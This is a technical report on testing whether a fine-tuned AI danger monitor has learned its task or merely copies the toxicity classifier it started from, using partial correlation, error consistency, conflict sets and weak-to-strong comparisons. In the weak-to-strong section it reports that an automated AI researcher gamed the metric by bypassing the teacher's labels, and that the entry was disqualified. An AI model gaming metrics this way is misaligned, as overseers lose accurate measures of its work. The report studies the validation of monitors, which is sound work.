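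| C | P | C with Y | P with Y | C with Y, given P | P with Y, given C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ResNet-18 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-152 | ResNet-50 | 0.021 | 0.037 | 0.003 | 0.030 |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.019 |

Subtracting ResNet-18's features leaves most of the association between ViT, a vision transformer, and the class names, but subtracting ViT's features leaves little of ResNet-18's association. ResNet-50 and VGG-19 are equally strongly associated with the names, but each contains some information that the other lacks. ResNet-152 adds almost nothing to ResNet-50, although it is more accurate (82.5% against 79.0%).

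That last result depends on the choice of Y. A network can separate all 1,000 classes perfectly and still place them at distances that don't match those between their names in BERT. So ResNet-152 may well have learned things that ResNet-50 hasn't, but that are unrelated to what the names mean.

All these values are small, and Zhen and colleagues give no confidence intervals. ViT's own association with the names should be the same whichever network it is paired with, but it varies between 0.042 and 0.044, probably because they averaged it over small batches of pictures. Given that variation, the 0.003 for ResNet-152 is hard to distinguish from zero. Even a true zero would not prove that C adds nothing, because partial distance correlation is not an exact test of conditional independence.

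Zhen and colleagues also used these measures during training. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a network C both to classify well and to have a high partial distance correlation with the class names given P. Heat maps for a few example pictures suggest that C, a ViT, then relied more on parts of the object that P, a ResNet, had ignored. A developer could train a monitor in the same way to learn information that P lacks, but would then need a different measure to test whether this had worked, because the training would have raised this one directly.

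In another experiment, they trained pairs of networks on the same labels and penalised the second when its features correlated with the first's. With small photographs, accuracy fell only from 89.1% to 87.6%. Pictures altered to fool the first network fooled the second less often, and under one attack the second's accuracy was 59% instead of 49%. The effect on accuracy with unaltered pictures ranged from a loss of about five percentage points for a small network on ImageNet to a gain of one point for ResNet-152. Some of the resemblance between networks trained on the same task is therefore avoidable, so a high correlation between reference models and P does not show how much resemblance the task requires.

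### What a student has that its teacher lacks

Distillation is the closest of these cases to fine-tuning, because C learns from P's outputs or internal features. In *On Explaining Knowledge Distillation*, Adhane, Dehshibi and colleagues (2024) used partial distance correlation to study what a student network gains from its teacher. Their method subtracts the features that the student shares with a "base model" and maps the remaining "distilled features" as a heat map. They do the reverse to find the "residual features", which the base model has and the student lacks.

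The base model is meant to be a network with the student's architecture that learned without a teacher. But when student and teacher had the same architecture, Adhane and colleagues used the teacher itself as the base model. In that case, the "distilled features" are those the student has and its teacher lacks, so they can't be features the student copied unchanged from the teacher, although the term is easily misread that way.

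To measure how relevant these features were, Adhane and colleagues ran only the highlighted parts of each picture through the network again and calculated the distance correlation between the network's features and BERT's embeddings of the class names. They repeated this at four depths, for three distillation methods and two sets of pictures. The student's distilled features scored higher than the teacher's residual features in 21 of the 24 comparisons. The largest difference was 0.0258 against 0.0012, at the deepest layer, for a student that had learned to tell cats from dogs using its teacher's internal features.

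This suggests that the students learned something useful that their teachers lacked, but it isn't a proper test. When the highlighted parts go through the student again, its features can include things it shares with the teacher, so the final score no longer excludes the teacher's influence. Adhane and colleagues also give no confidence intervals for these scores. With only two classes, BERT adds nothing to a plain label, because there is only one distance between "cat" and "dog".

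When the teacher was much larger than the student, the base model was a separate network without a teacher, so it serves as a reference model R. The distilled features of a small student (ResNet-18) that learned directly from a large teacher (ResNet-101) were less relevant than R's residual features, scoring 0.0011 against 0.0018 at the deepest layer. With a medium-sized network as an intermediate teacher, the student's score rose to 0.0076. Because R had no teacher, these differences concern the effect of teaching and do not show whether the student had learned anything that its teacher hadn't.

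### Which conclusion each control supports

| Study | What the researchers compared | What they controlled for | What a high value supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achara and colleagues | C's and P's rankings of image regions | R's ranking | C relies on the same regions as P more than R does |
| Fukiage | C's loss and human ratings | A distance in P's representation | C has information about Y that this distance lacks |
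| Zhen and colleagues | C's features and the class names | P's features | C's features reflect Y in ways that P's do not |
| Adhane and colleagues | The student's features and the class names | The teacher, or a network without one | The student differs usefully from its teacher, or teaching made a useful difference |

A component can have a high value whether researchers control for R or for P. C probably would have had a high value in both cases on faces, where it relied heavily on sex but also responded to something else.

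If the developer has no human ratings, the reference model's scores can be used instead. The partial correlation r(C,R | P) then shows whether C has anything in common with R, an independently built danger monitor, beyond what P's score explains. This is weaker evidence than r(C,Y | P), because C and R can be correlated when both make the same mistakes as well as when both are right.

The developer also has to decide whether to control for P's score or for its features. The running example's $C = 0.8u + 0.6v$ has a partial correlation of 0.385 because P's score uses only $u$. But P's representation contains both $u$ and $v$, so regressing $C$ on them leaves no residual. The same is true of any new linear head on P's frozen representation. Controlling for P's features therefore cannot show whether such a head has learned to use information that P's own head does not use.

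## Comparing mistakes instead of scores

When the component C and the pretrained classifier P both flag a dangerous message, the danger is enough to explain their agreement, whether or not the models share an origin. But when both miss a polite request for dangerous help, or both flag a harmless insult, the target Y can't explain the agreement, and a shared origin becomes more likely. Comparing mistakes requires yes-or-no classifications instead of scores, so the developer first chooses a threshold for each model and treats P's "toxic" label as though it meant "dangerous".

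### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to find out whether image networks and people fail on the same pictures. It applies Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, to whether each answer was right or wrong:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_C\,a_P + (1-a_C)(1-a_P).$$

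Here $a_C$ and $a_P$ are the two models' accuracies, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which the models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were independent.

Suppose C and P are both 80% accurate, and are both right or both wrong on 850 of 1,000 messages. If their mistakes were independent, they would be both right or both wrong on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of messages, so κ is (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. They are both wrong on 125 messages, compared with 40 expected by chance.

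Error consistency (κ) separates the two monitors from the start of the report, which were both 85% accurate. The toxicity classifier with its output renamed has a κ of 1 with P. The monitor that was right on all 150 messages where the labels disagreed, and wrong on 150 others, has a κ of −0.18 with P.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret κ by considering a classifier that repeats another's result with some probability and otherwise answers independently. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals that probability. The developer would therefore see a κ of 0.53 if C repeated P's result on 53% of messages. But this κ doesn't prove that C did so, because hard messages can also make unrelated models fail together.

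A model can copy P and still make different mistakes, because it can use a different threshold. Similar mistakes are therefore not necessary for copying, although Geirhos and colleagues call them a necessary but not sufficient condition for two systems to use the same strategy. Suppose 200 of 1,000 messages are dangerous, and P flags 400 messages, 150 of them dangerous. C ranks the messages exactly as P does but flags only the top 150, of which 110 are dangerous. C is a pure copy, yet κ is only 0.29. If the developer lowers C's threshold until it also flags 400 messages, κ rises to 1.

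### Unequal accuracy and small samples

Two models with very different accuracies can't have a high κ. If C is 95% accurate and P is 70% accurate, C is wrong on 50 of 1,000 messages and P on 300. Even if P makes all 50 of C's mistakes, it is also wrong on 250 messages that C gets right, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is at most 0.75. The expected agreement is 0.68, as in the earlier example, so κ is at most (0.75 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.22.

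Fine-tuning usually makes C more accurate than P at the new task, so a low κ may only reflect that difference in accuracy. The developer should report the highest possible κ next to the actual one, or count how many of C's mistakes P also makes. In this case, P makes all of them, compared with the 30% expected by chance. If one model is perfect, κ is zero no matter how the other performs.

Estimates of error consistency are also imprecise, and earlier studies often left out confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues calculate them by bootstrapping the items. In their simulations, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. For the κ of 0.53 from 1,000 messages, the interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.60, so the developer couldn't reliably tell C from a reference model R whose κ with P is 0.50.

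Klein and colleagues then reanalysed a well-known comparison of 52 image networks with human observers. They still found that people's mistakes resemble other people's more than networks' mistakes do. But the ranking of the networks was much less certain, because every network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten could have been second in similarity to human mistakes. Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 items and aiming for an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%, because very accurate models make too few mistakes to compare.

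### Which wrong answer each model gives

When a task has more than two classes, two models can both get an item wrong but choose different classes. Error consistency counts this as agreement. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) give the example of one system that mistakes bears for cats and another that mistakes them for books. They propose misclassification agreement, which takes only the items that both systems got wrong and calculates Cohen's kappa on the classes they chose.

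Suppose C and P sort messages by type of danger, such as weapons, poisons or hacking, and both are wrong on the same 125 messages. They choose the same wrong class for 100 of these, or 80%. If 40% agreement would be expected by chance, given how often each model chooses each class, misclassification agreement is (0.80 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 0.67. The measure is useless for a yes-or-no monitor, because two models that are both wrong on a message must have given the same answer.

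Xu and colleagues compare this to a multiple-choice exam. Two students who keep choosing the same wrong options may share a misunderstanding, but the questions may also be ambiguous. Similarly, many unrelated models might choose "weapons" for a message about cleaning a gun.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also take account of the models' confidence. If one model gives "dangerous" a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.49, their verdicts are opposite although their outputs are almost identical. Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), has the same form as κ but replaces the two agreement terms with

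$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sum_{o} q_C(o)\,q_P(o), \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \bar q_C\,\bar q_P + (1-\bar q_C)(1-\bar q_P)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \frac{1}{k_x-1}.$$

Here $q_C(o)$ and $q_P(o)$ are the models' probabilities for answer $o$ on item $x$, $\bar q_C$ and $\bar q_P$ are their average probabilities for the correct answer, and $k_x$ is the number of possible answers. The first formula is the chance that the models agree if each picks its answer at random according to its probabilities. The second assumes that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong answers.

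When CAPA is used to test for copying, even an exact duplicate can score well below 1. Suppose P is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.9. Its average probability for the correct answer is 0.74, so the expected agreement is 0.615. Its agreement with itself is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, so its CAPA with itself is only 0.53. The developer should therefore compare C's CAPA with P against P's CAPA with itself. Alternatively, the developer can give each chosen answer a probability of 1, which makes CAPA equal to error consistency for yes-or-no tasks.

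### How often unrelated models make the same mistakes

Separately trained models make many of the same mistakes, so the developer can't infer copying just because C and P share more mistakes than chance predicts. When Geirhos and colleagues tested image networks on line drawings, they found the highest error consistency, 0.79, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18. These networks differ in design and depth but learned from the same photographs. The κ of 0.53 in the example above would not stand out among such networks.

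Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found these patterns systematic enough to sort the models into a family tree of sorts. In addition to the résumé study described earlier, Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong:

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
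|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Both sources are public leaderboards, and the percentages are averages over all pairs. On Helm, a language model and a version of a related model that can also process images gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Agreement of 60% is ordinary, but 97% would be a good reason to suspect that one model derives from the other.

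The two leaderboards differ in what predicts shared mistakes. On Helm, agreement on wrong answers was about 5 percentage points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, and only 2 points higher when both models came from the same company. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy went with a rise of about 1 point, while a shared company or architecture each went with a rise of around 7. Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes when they compared 130 models only with models from other developers. Question difficulty seemed to explain little of this trend. The link between accuracy and shared mistakes is another reason to choose reference models that are about as accurate as C.

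Random choice is a poor baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead estimate from other models how tempting each wrong answer is. They studied 38 language models, or 703 pairs, on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they took all the cases in which at least one model was wrong and calculated the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. They compared this with

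$$\frac{e_C\,e_P}{e_C + e_P - e_C\,e_P}\;\bar h,$$

where $e_C$ and $e_P$ are the models' error rates (for C and P, in this case) and $\bar h$ is how often the other models agree on a wrong answer when they are wrong, averaged over the questions.

In the example with several types of danger, at least one model is wrong on 275 messages and both choose the same wrong class on 100 of them, a share of 0.36. If $\bar h$ is 0.6, the expected share is 0.11 × 0.6, or 0.07. Scaling the excess as for κ gives 0.32. This baseline adjusts for tempting answers but not for hard questions, because the first factor assumes the two models fail independently, so even unrelated models should usually have a value above zero.

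Tieman and Markou also measured how similarly the models wrote on unrelated prompts by testing how well patterns in one model's text helped to compress another's. The corrected measure of shared mistakes averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike. After they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between difference in writing and shared mistakes was only −0.22, though it was negative on all ten benchmarks. A developer could use the same correction for C and P, but would have to compare the result with the values for P paired with each of several reference models.

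Wrong labels can also make good models look like copies. Suppose two independently built monitors correctly classify 1,000 messages as dangerous or safe, but 5% of the labels are wrong. Both monitors will seem to fail on the same 50 messages, and κ will be 1.

Labels from a language model can have the opposite effect. If the labelling model makes the same mistakes as C and P, those mistakes count as correct answers and disappear from the comparison. Kim and colleagues found that language models used as judges overrate less accurate models for this reason. Goel and colleagues found that all nine of their judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. The developer should have people check the labels, at least for messages where C and P agree.

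### Building a conflict set

In ordinary traffic, P's mistakes come from hard messages, wrong labels, and messages on which toxicity and danger conflict. Only the conflicting messages directly test whether C still follows the old task, so it makes sense to collect many of them in a conflict set.

Geirhos and colleagues used a similar design from earlier vision research, with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The answer can show whether a system relied on shape or texture. On 1,280 trials with these pictures, error consistency was 0.33 between people but only 0.07 between people and the network ResNet-50.

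For the monitor, the developer could proceed as follows:

1. Write messages in groups of four: a dangerous request and a similar harmless one, each in a polite and a rude version.
2. Have raters judge the danger without seeing any model's output, and drop groups on which they disagree.
3. Run P and keep the groups in which it marks both rude messages as toxic and neither polite one.
4. Keep the whole set out of C's training data, and don't use C's scores to choose messages.

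The polite dangerous messages and the rude harmless ones form the conflict set. The other two are controls, on which toxicity and danger give the same answer. The table gives the share of each kind that four idealised monitors would flag:

| Message | Copy of P | Danger monitor | Inverted copy of P | Flags rude or dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, dangerous | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rude, harmless | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
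| Rude, dangerous | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Polite, harmless | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The inverted copy classifies every conflict case correctly, and only the controls distinguish it from a real danger monitor. The monitor in the last column has learned to flag danger but still flags toxicity, which seems a likely result of light fine-tuning. It gets half the conflict set right, the same as random guessing would, so the developer should report the two kinds of conflict separately.

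### Reading the result

The groups of four also allow a more direct test for copying. If P gives the dangerous and harmless versions almost the same score, a copy has no basis for distinguishing them, whatever function of P's score it uses. Suppose C flags 60 of 100 polite dangerous messages and 10 of 100 polite harmless ones with matching P scores. The difference is 50 percentage points (95% interval about 39 to 61), so C has information about danger that P's score lacks. Unlike partial correlation, this test does not require fitting the right curve to P's scores, because the developer has already held them nearly constant.

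Error consistency is also easy to interpret when there are equal numbers of conflicts and controls. P is right on every control and wrong on every conflict, so its accuracy is 50% and the expected agreement is 0.5 whatever C's accuracy is. κ then equals C's accuracy on the controls minus its accuracy on the conflicts. If C is right on 95% of controls and 60% of conflicts, κ is 0.35. Klein and colleagues also recommend a reference classifier with 50% accuracy because, in their model, κ then equals the share of repeated answers even when the other classifier's accuracy is different.

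A good result on the conflict set may not carry over to ordinary messages. People who write test messages tend to make the danger obvious, so C may have learned to recognise words such as "poison" and still rely on toxicity when a request is vague. Suppose 150 of every 1,000 ordinary messages are conflicts, and C is right on 95% of the other 850. Its overall accuracy is then 90% if it is right on 60% of the conflicts, and 84% if it is right on only 20% of them. A renamed toxicity classifier would score 85%.

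Vision research gives some reason to expect such differences. Geirhos and colleagues found that more accurate networks made more human-like mistakes on silhouettes but less human-like ones on ordinary photographs. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted distorted pictures by how hard people found them. Vision-language models made the most consistently human-like mistakes, but whether convolutional networks or vision transformers came closer to people depended on the difficulty. A conflict set should therefore include both obvious and subtle requests, with separate results for each.

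The developer can also look for conflicts in real traffic by having people rate a random sample and selecting the messages where their ratings contradict P's classification. These conflicts are more realistic, but some will be the raters' mistakes. If raters mislabel 5% of messages at random, about 43 of the 850 messages that P classifies correctly will look like conflicts, along with 142 of the 150 real ones. A perfect danger monitor would seem to fail on 23% of these apparent conflicts, so a second group of raters should check them before the developer uses them to judge C.

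## Training experiments in which the answer is known

Every test described so far can give a wrong answer, and the result for C alone does not show whether the test was right. A developer can check a test by running it on components whose history is known. A deliberate copy is a component built to reproduce the pretrained classifier P. A clean control has learned the new task without access to P's weights or outputs. A test for new information about the target Y should find none in the copies and some in the controls.

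### Building the copies and the controls

For the monitor in the running example, the developer could proceed as follows:

1. Make copies by arithmetic from P's scores on the 1,000 held-out messages: invert the scores, turn them into two values at a threshold, or add random noise.
2. Train further copies to predict P's scores instead of the human ratings. They should have C's architecture and settings but start from the language model that P was built from, because a network that starts as P has nothing to learn from P's scores.
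3. Train clean controls on the human ratings, from starting models unrelated to P. The five reference models R already fit this description.
4. Run the test on all of these components, with the same messages as for C.

At the 5% significance level, the test should report learning for about one in 20 noisy copies. If it does so for four or more out of 20, something is probably wrong, because that would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. This calculation assumes that the noise in each copy is independent. Trained copies may share errors, in which case 20 of them provide less evidence.

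The copy with two output values is a particularly useful check, because it has a partial correlation of about 0.41 if the ratings also jump at P's midpoint. A developer who saw this value would know to use a more flexible regression for C.

### The smallest amount of learning the test can detect

A test that separates pure copies from good danger monitors may still miss a component that has learned only a little. To find the limit, the developer can make a series of components between the two extremes. In the running example, $u$ stood for abusive wording, $v$ for requests for instructions and $n$ for random noise. Let

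$$C_a = 0.8u + 0.6\left(a\,v + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;n\right),$$

where $a$ runs from 0 (the noisy copy) to 1 (the monitor that learned). Every component in the series correlates with P at 0.80, and its partial correlation with the ratings is $0.385a$. With 1,000 messages, the test detects them this often:

| $a$ | Partial correlation | Test reports learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 23% |
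| 0.2 | 0.08 | 68% |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.385 | nearly always |

The test reaches a detection rate of 80% at $a = 0.23$, where only about 5% of the variance in what fine-tuning added is real information and the rest is noise. With 10,000 messages, the test could reach the same rate with $a$ as low as 0.07.

A real developer can't observe $v$, but can replace it with a clean control's score minus what P predicts. Developers can also train copies on labels that are mostly P's scores and partly human ratings, and increase the share of human ratings until the test detects new behaviour. This is closer to real fine-tuning, but it's harder to predict how much each copy will learn. Ramesh and colleagues weakened the teacher's influence by adding random noise to its scores before training the student.

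The developer can check the comparison with reference models in the same way, by mixing P's scores into those of a clean control. Suppose a typical reference model's score correlates with P's at 0.71. A weighted average of seven parts its score to one part P's raises the correlation to 0.77. This is the top of the range expected for monitors built without P, so the test would flag about half of such mixtures. The test is therefore quite sensitive to P's influence, at least when that influence is a simple weighted average.

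### Tasks with a known overlap

Mohamud and Brink could set the overlap between their tasks exactly. In the two-digit pictures described earlier, where Alice's network (P) reads the left digit and Bob's (C) the right, the two digits are the same with probability β. Otherwise the right digit is random. To see how β relates to correlation, take any digit, such as 3. Each side shows a 3 one time in ten, and both do so with probability β/10 + (1 − β)/100. The correlation between "the left digit is a 3" and "the right digit is a 3" is therefore

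$$\frac{\dfrac{\beta}{10}+\dfrac{1-\beta}{100}-\dfrac{1}{100}}{\dfrac{9}{100}} = \beta.$$

This makes the pictures good for testing methods of detecting copying. If Alice's network never misread the left digit, passing on its answers would give the correct right digit in β + (1 − β)/10 of cases, which is 82% at β = 0.8. The remaining 18% of pictures form a conflict set, and nobody has to judge which pictures belong in it.

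At β = 0, passing on Alice's answers gives only 10% accuracy, the same as guessing. In one experiment, Mohamud and Brink also set all of Alice's initial weights for the right half of the picture to zero, so that her network started out blind to Bob's digit. Bob then refitted only the output layer:

| Left digit (Alice) | Right digit (Bob) | Alice's accuracy | Bob's accuracy after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
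| Handwritten | Handwritten | 98% | 49% |
| Handwritten | House number | 98% | 20% |
| House number | Handwritten | 79% | 69% |
| House number | House number | 80% | 19% |

Bob did about as well as when Alice's weights started at random values. Training had changed the zero weights slightly, enough to let some information about the right digit through. Alice's answers can't explain any of the accuracy above 10%, so a test that classified Bob's network as a pure copy of those answers would be wrong.

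Mohamud and Brink then moved to photographs. Alice's network learned to tell cats from dogs, with an accuracy of about 94%. Bob had four new tasks, and tried each one with Alice's network unchanged and again after refitting the output layer:

| Bob's task | Training images | Test images | Accuracy before refitting | Effect of refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel or bed | 1,348 | 338 | High | Improved |
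| Cattle or bed | 3,680 | 920 | High | Improved |
| Coffee or coin | 2,296 | 574 | Slightly below 50% | Improved more |
| Coffee or bread | 3,680 | 920 | Slightly below 50% | Improved more |

Mohamud and Brink expected the animal tasks to overlap with Alice's, because camels and cattle, like dogs, are mostly outdoors in photographs, while beds are indoors. Reuse alone accounts for most of Bob's success on those two tasks, but none of it on the coffee tasks. The gains on the coffee tasks are larger partly because a network that starts near 50% has more room to improve. Mohamud and Brink also made only an informed guess about the overlap between the photographic tasks, whereas they controlled it in the digit experiments.

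The developer of a monitor can easily make the same comparison by scoring P, unchanged, on the new task. In the running example, P's raw score already correlates with the danger ratings at 0.50, so only the rise to 0.60 needs explanation beyond reuse. The number of layers worth keeping may offer another clue. When the two tasks had little in common, Bob did better if he kept only the lower layers of Alice's network and retrained the rest. Mohamud and Brink suggest that one could infer the overlap between the tasks from the best number of layers to retrain, but this is still a hypothesis.

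### Networks trained to imitate a teacher

Knowledge distillation produces deliberate copies on a large scale, but they are often imperfect. In 2021 experiments by Stanton and colleagues on photographs in 100 categories, small students (ResNet-20) chose the same category as their identically built teachers on only 77% of test pictures. With larger networks and a teacher that was the average of five networks, the best agreement was 86%.

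Stanton and colleagues also trained a control student in the same way, but on the outputs of an independent teacher, and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. It often agreed almost as much as the student trained on the first teacher's outputs. In those cases, the agreement rate barely distinguishes a network trained to copy the teacher from one that had no access to it.

Their experiment with film reviews is more like the monitor's case, because each review is either positive or negative. The teacher was 79.4% accurate, the student was 80.4% accurate, and they agreed on 86.5% of reviews. These figures give an error consistency (κ) of about 0.58, so a moderate κ does not rule out copying. This value is close to the 0.53 in the earlier example and well below the 0.79 for two separately trained image networks.

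The students' disagreement with their teachers does not seem to come from too little capacity or too few examples. Doubling the student's depth raised agreement by only two or three percentage points, and students failed to match their teachers even on the training pictures. A ResNet-20 student agreed with its teacher on 79% of these pictures after 300 passes through them, and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues conclude that training settles on a poor solution, although a perfect one exists, namely the teacher's own weights.

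They confirmed this by starting students part of the way towards that solution. Each student began with the weights

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{random}}.$$

Students disagreed with the teacher significantly when λ was 0.25 or below, but agreement jumped to nearly 100% at 0.375. Starting students from the teacher's initial weights did not affect agreement.

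This matters for fine-tuning because C starts from P's final weights (λ = 1). If C then disagrees with P, difficulty in imitating P is a poor explanation. The disagreement must come from the new training, though that training may have added only noise. Low agreement is much weaker evidence against copying for a component that started from other weights and learned from P's outputs.

Later work has not overturned the main finding. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again found that students do not fully agree with their teachers, across several datasets and amounts of training data. It also found that the students that gained most from distillation had the largest increases in agreement with the teacher, relative to a comparison student trained on the same amount of data. Ramesh and colleagues found that distilled language models agreed with their teachers more than ordinarily fine-tuned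 models did. So training a model to copy a teacher does increase their agreement, but a developer needs comparison models to detect the increase.

The developer should therefore compare the monitor's correlation of 0.80 with P to the correlations for both trained copies and clean controls. If the trained copies reach 0.97, C resembles P much less closely than a network trained only to imitate P. If they reach only 0.82, C resembles P about as closely as such a network does.

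### Students that outperform the model they imitate

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) introduced this set-up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to model a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak supervisor corresponds to P and the strong student to C. A "ceiling" model, which has the student's architecture but learns from the true labels, serves as R. Unlike the monitor, the student does not start from P's weights, so it can copy P only through the labels.

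The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. If $a_P$, $a_C$ and $a_R$ are the three accuracies,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_C - a_P}{a_R - a_P}.$$

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 when the student is only as accurate as its supervisor and 1 when it is as accurate as the ceiling model. If the supervisor is 70% accurate, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 0.5. The PGR becomes unreliable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. With a gap of two percentage points, an error of one point in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.5.

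Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. On chess puzzles, PGR ranged from about zero with the weakest supervisors to above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. PGR was lowest for reward models, at about 0.1.

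PGR does not measure copying, however. The developer also needs the student–supervisor agreement $A$, the share of test items on which the two give the same answer. For yes-or-no tasks, the share of items that both get wrong is

$$b = \frac{A - a_C - a_P + 1}{2}.$$

Suppose the 80% student agrees with its 70% supervisor on 80 of 100 items. Then both are wrong on 15, so the student repeats half of the supervisor's 30 mistakes. Another student, also 80% accurate, might agree with the supervisor on only 62 items and repeat six of its mistakes, the number expected by chance. Both students have a PGR of 0.5, but only the first shows signs of imitation.

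Burns and colleagues found that the student's agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which they take as a sign that students imitate some of the supervisor's errors. On a yes-or-no task, the formula implies that when agreement exceeds accuracy, more than half of the student's mistakes are also the supervisor's. Some of these shared mistakes could occur because the items are hard, and the ceiling model's agreement with the supervisor would show how many.

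Students' accuracy during training is better evidence of imitation because it doesn't depend on which items are hard. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping when this accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR on language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires the true labels. A developer could use this effect to make copies of varying strength by saving the student at several points in training.

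Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It also led students to imitate fewer mistakes. In a few cases, the student's answers matched the correct answers more often than they matched the labels it was trained on.

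These results probably understate the risk of copying in a fine-tuned component. Burns and colleagues point out that their strong models may not have had the features needed to imitate a weak model. A component fine-tuned from P starts with all of P's features, so imitating P is the easiest thing for it to learn.

### Weak-to-strong results since 2023

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for tasks with numerical targets and under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. The assumptions are essential, because the noisy copy in the running example disagrees with P but predicts the ratings less well. The paper also warns against training the student for too long, since it then fits the teacher's errors, as Burns and colleagues observed.

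In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 0.97. The copies' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, two areas for which they had not developed it. It brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.

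The 0.97 is probably too optimistic as a general estimate, because the automated researchers could see the PGR of each idea and keep the best. One of them also bypassed the teacher in mathematics, where it found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and had the strong model choose that answer every time. Anthropic disqualified the entry, but it shows that a high PGR doesn't necessarily mean the strong model learned anything from the teacher's labels.

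### Deliberate copies that learn something

Weak-to-strong generalisation complicates the test of C, because a network trained to imitate P may become more accurate than P. Suppose the developer trains a language model on P's toxicity scores. The model may smooth out P's random errors and become a better toxicity classifier. Its partial correlation with the danger ratings, controlling for P, would then be above zero, even though it was never trained on those ratings. The test would correctly detect information that is not in P's scores, but the model would no longer be a copy of P.

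The developer should therefore estimate the rate of false alarms from copies made by arithmetic, which can't contain anything that P's scores lack. The trained copies give a baseline for how much C could have gained from imitation alone. If their partial correlations are around 0.21, like that of the second noisy reading of toxicity described earlier, the monitor's 0.385 suggests that it learned something more from the human ratings. If they reach 0.35, imitating P would have produced nearly the same result, and the developer has little reason to think that C learned to recognise danger from the ratings.

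## Looking inside the fine-tuned model

In the running example, monitor C's score carries information about danger that the toxicity classifier P's score lacks. But P's score reduces its last hidden layer, which may contain hundreds of numbers, to one number. If that layer already encodes whether a message requests instructions, fine-tuning may only have connected C's output to that feature. Otherwise, fine-tuning has built a new feature. A monitor of each kind could produce identical scores on the test messages and still behave differently on new kinds of messages, because a monitor that uses one of P's old features will fail wherever that feature does.

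### The frozen-feature baseline

The simplest check is to see how well P's hidden layer predicts danger without any fine-tuning:

1. Run C's training messages through P and record the activations in its last hidden layer.
2. Train a linear head on these activations to predict the human ratings Y, leaving P's own weights frozen.
3. Score the 1,000 held-out messages with this head. Call the score F.
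4. Calculate r(C,Y | P,F), the partial correlation between C and Y controlling for both P and F.

With two controls, the formula has the same form as before, but partial correlations replace the plain ones:

$$r(C,Y \mid P,F) = \frac{r(C,Y \mid P) - r(C,F \mid P)\,r(F,Y \mid P)}{\sqrt{\left(1 - r(C,F \mid P)^2\right)\left(1 - r(F,Y \mid P)^2\right)}}.$$

The result depends on what P's last hidden layer contains about $v$, the feature for requests for instructions:

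| Monitor | What P's layer contains about $v$ | $r(C,Y \mid P)$ | $r(F,Y \mid P)$ | $r(C,Y \mid P,F)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | All of it | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0 |
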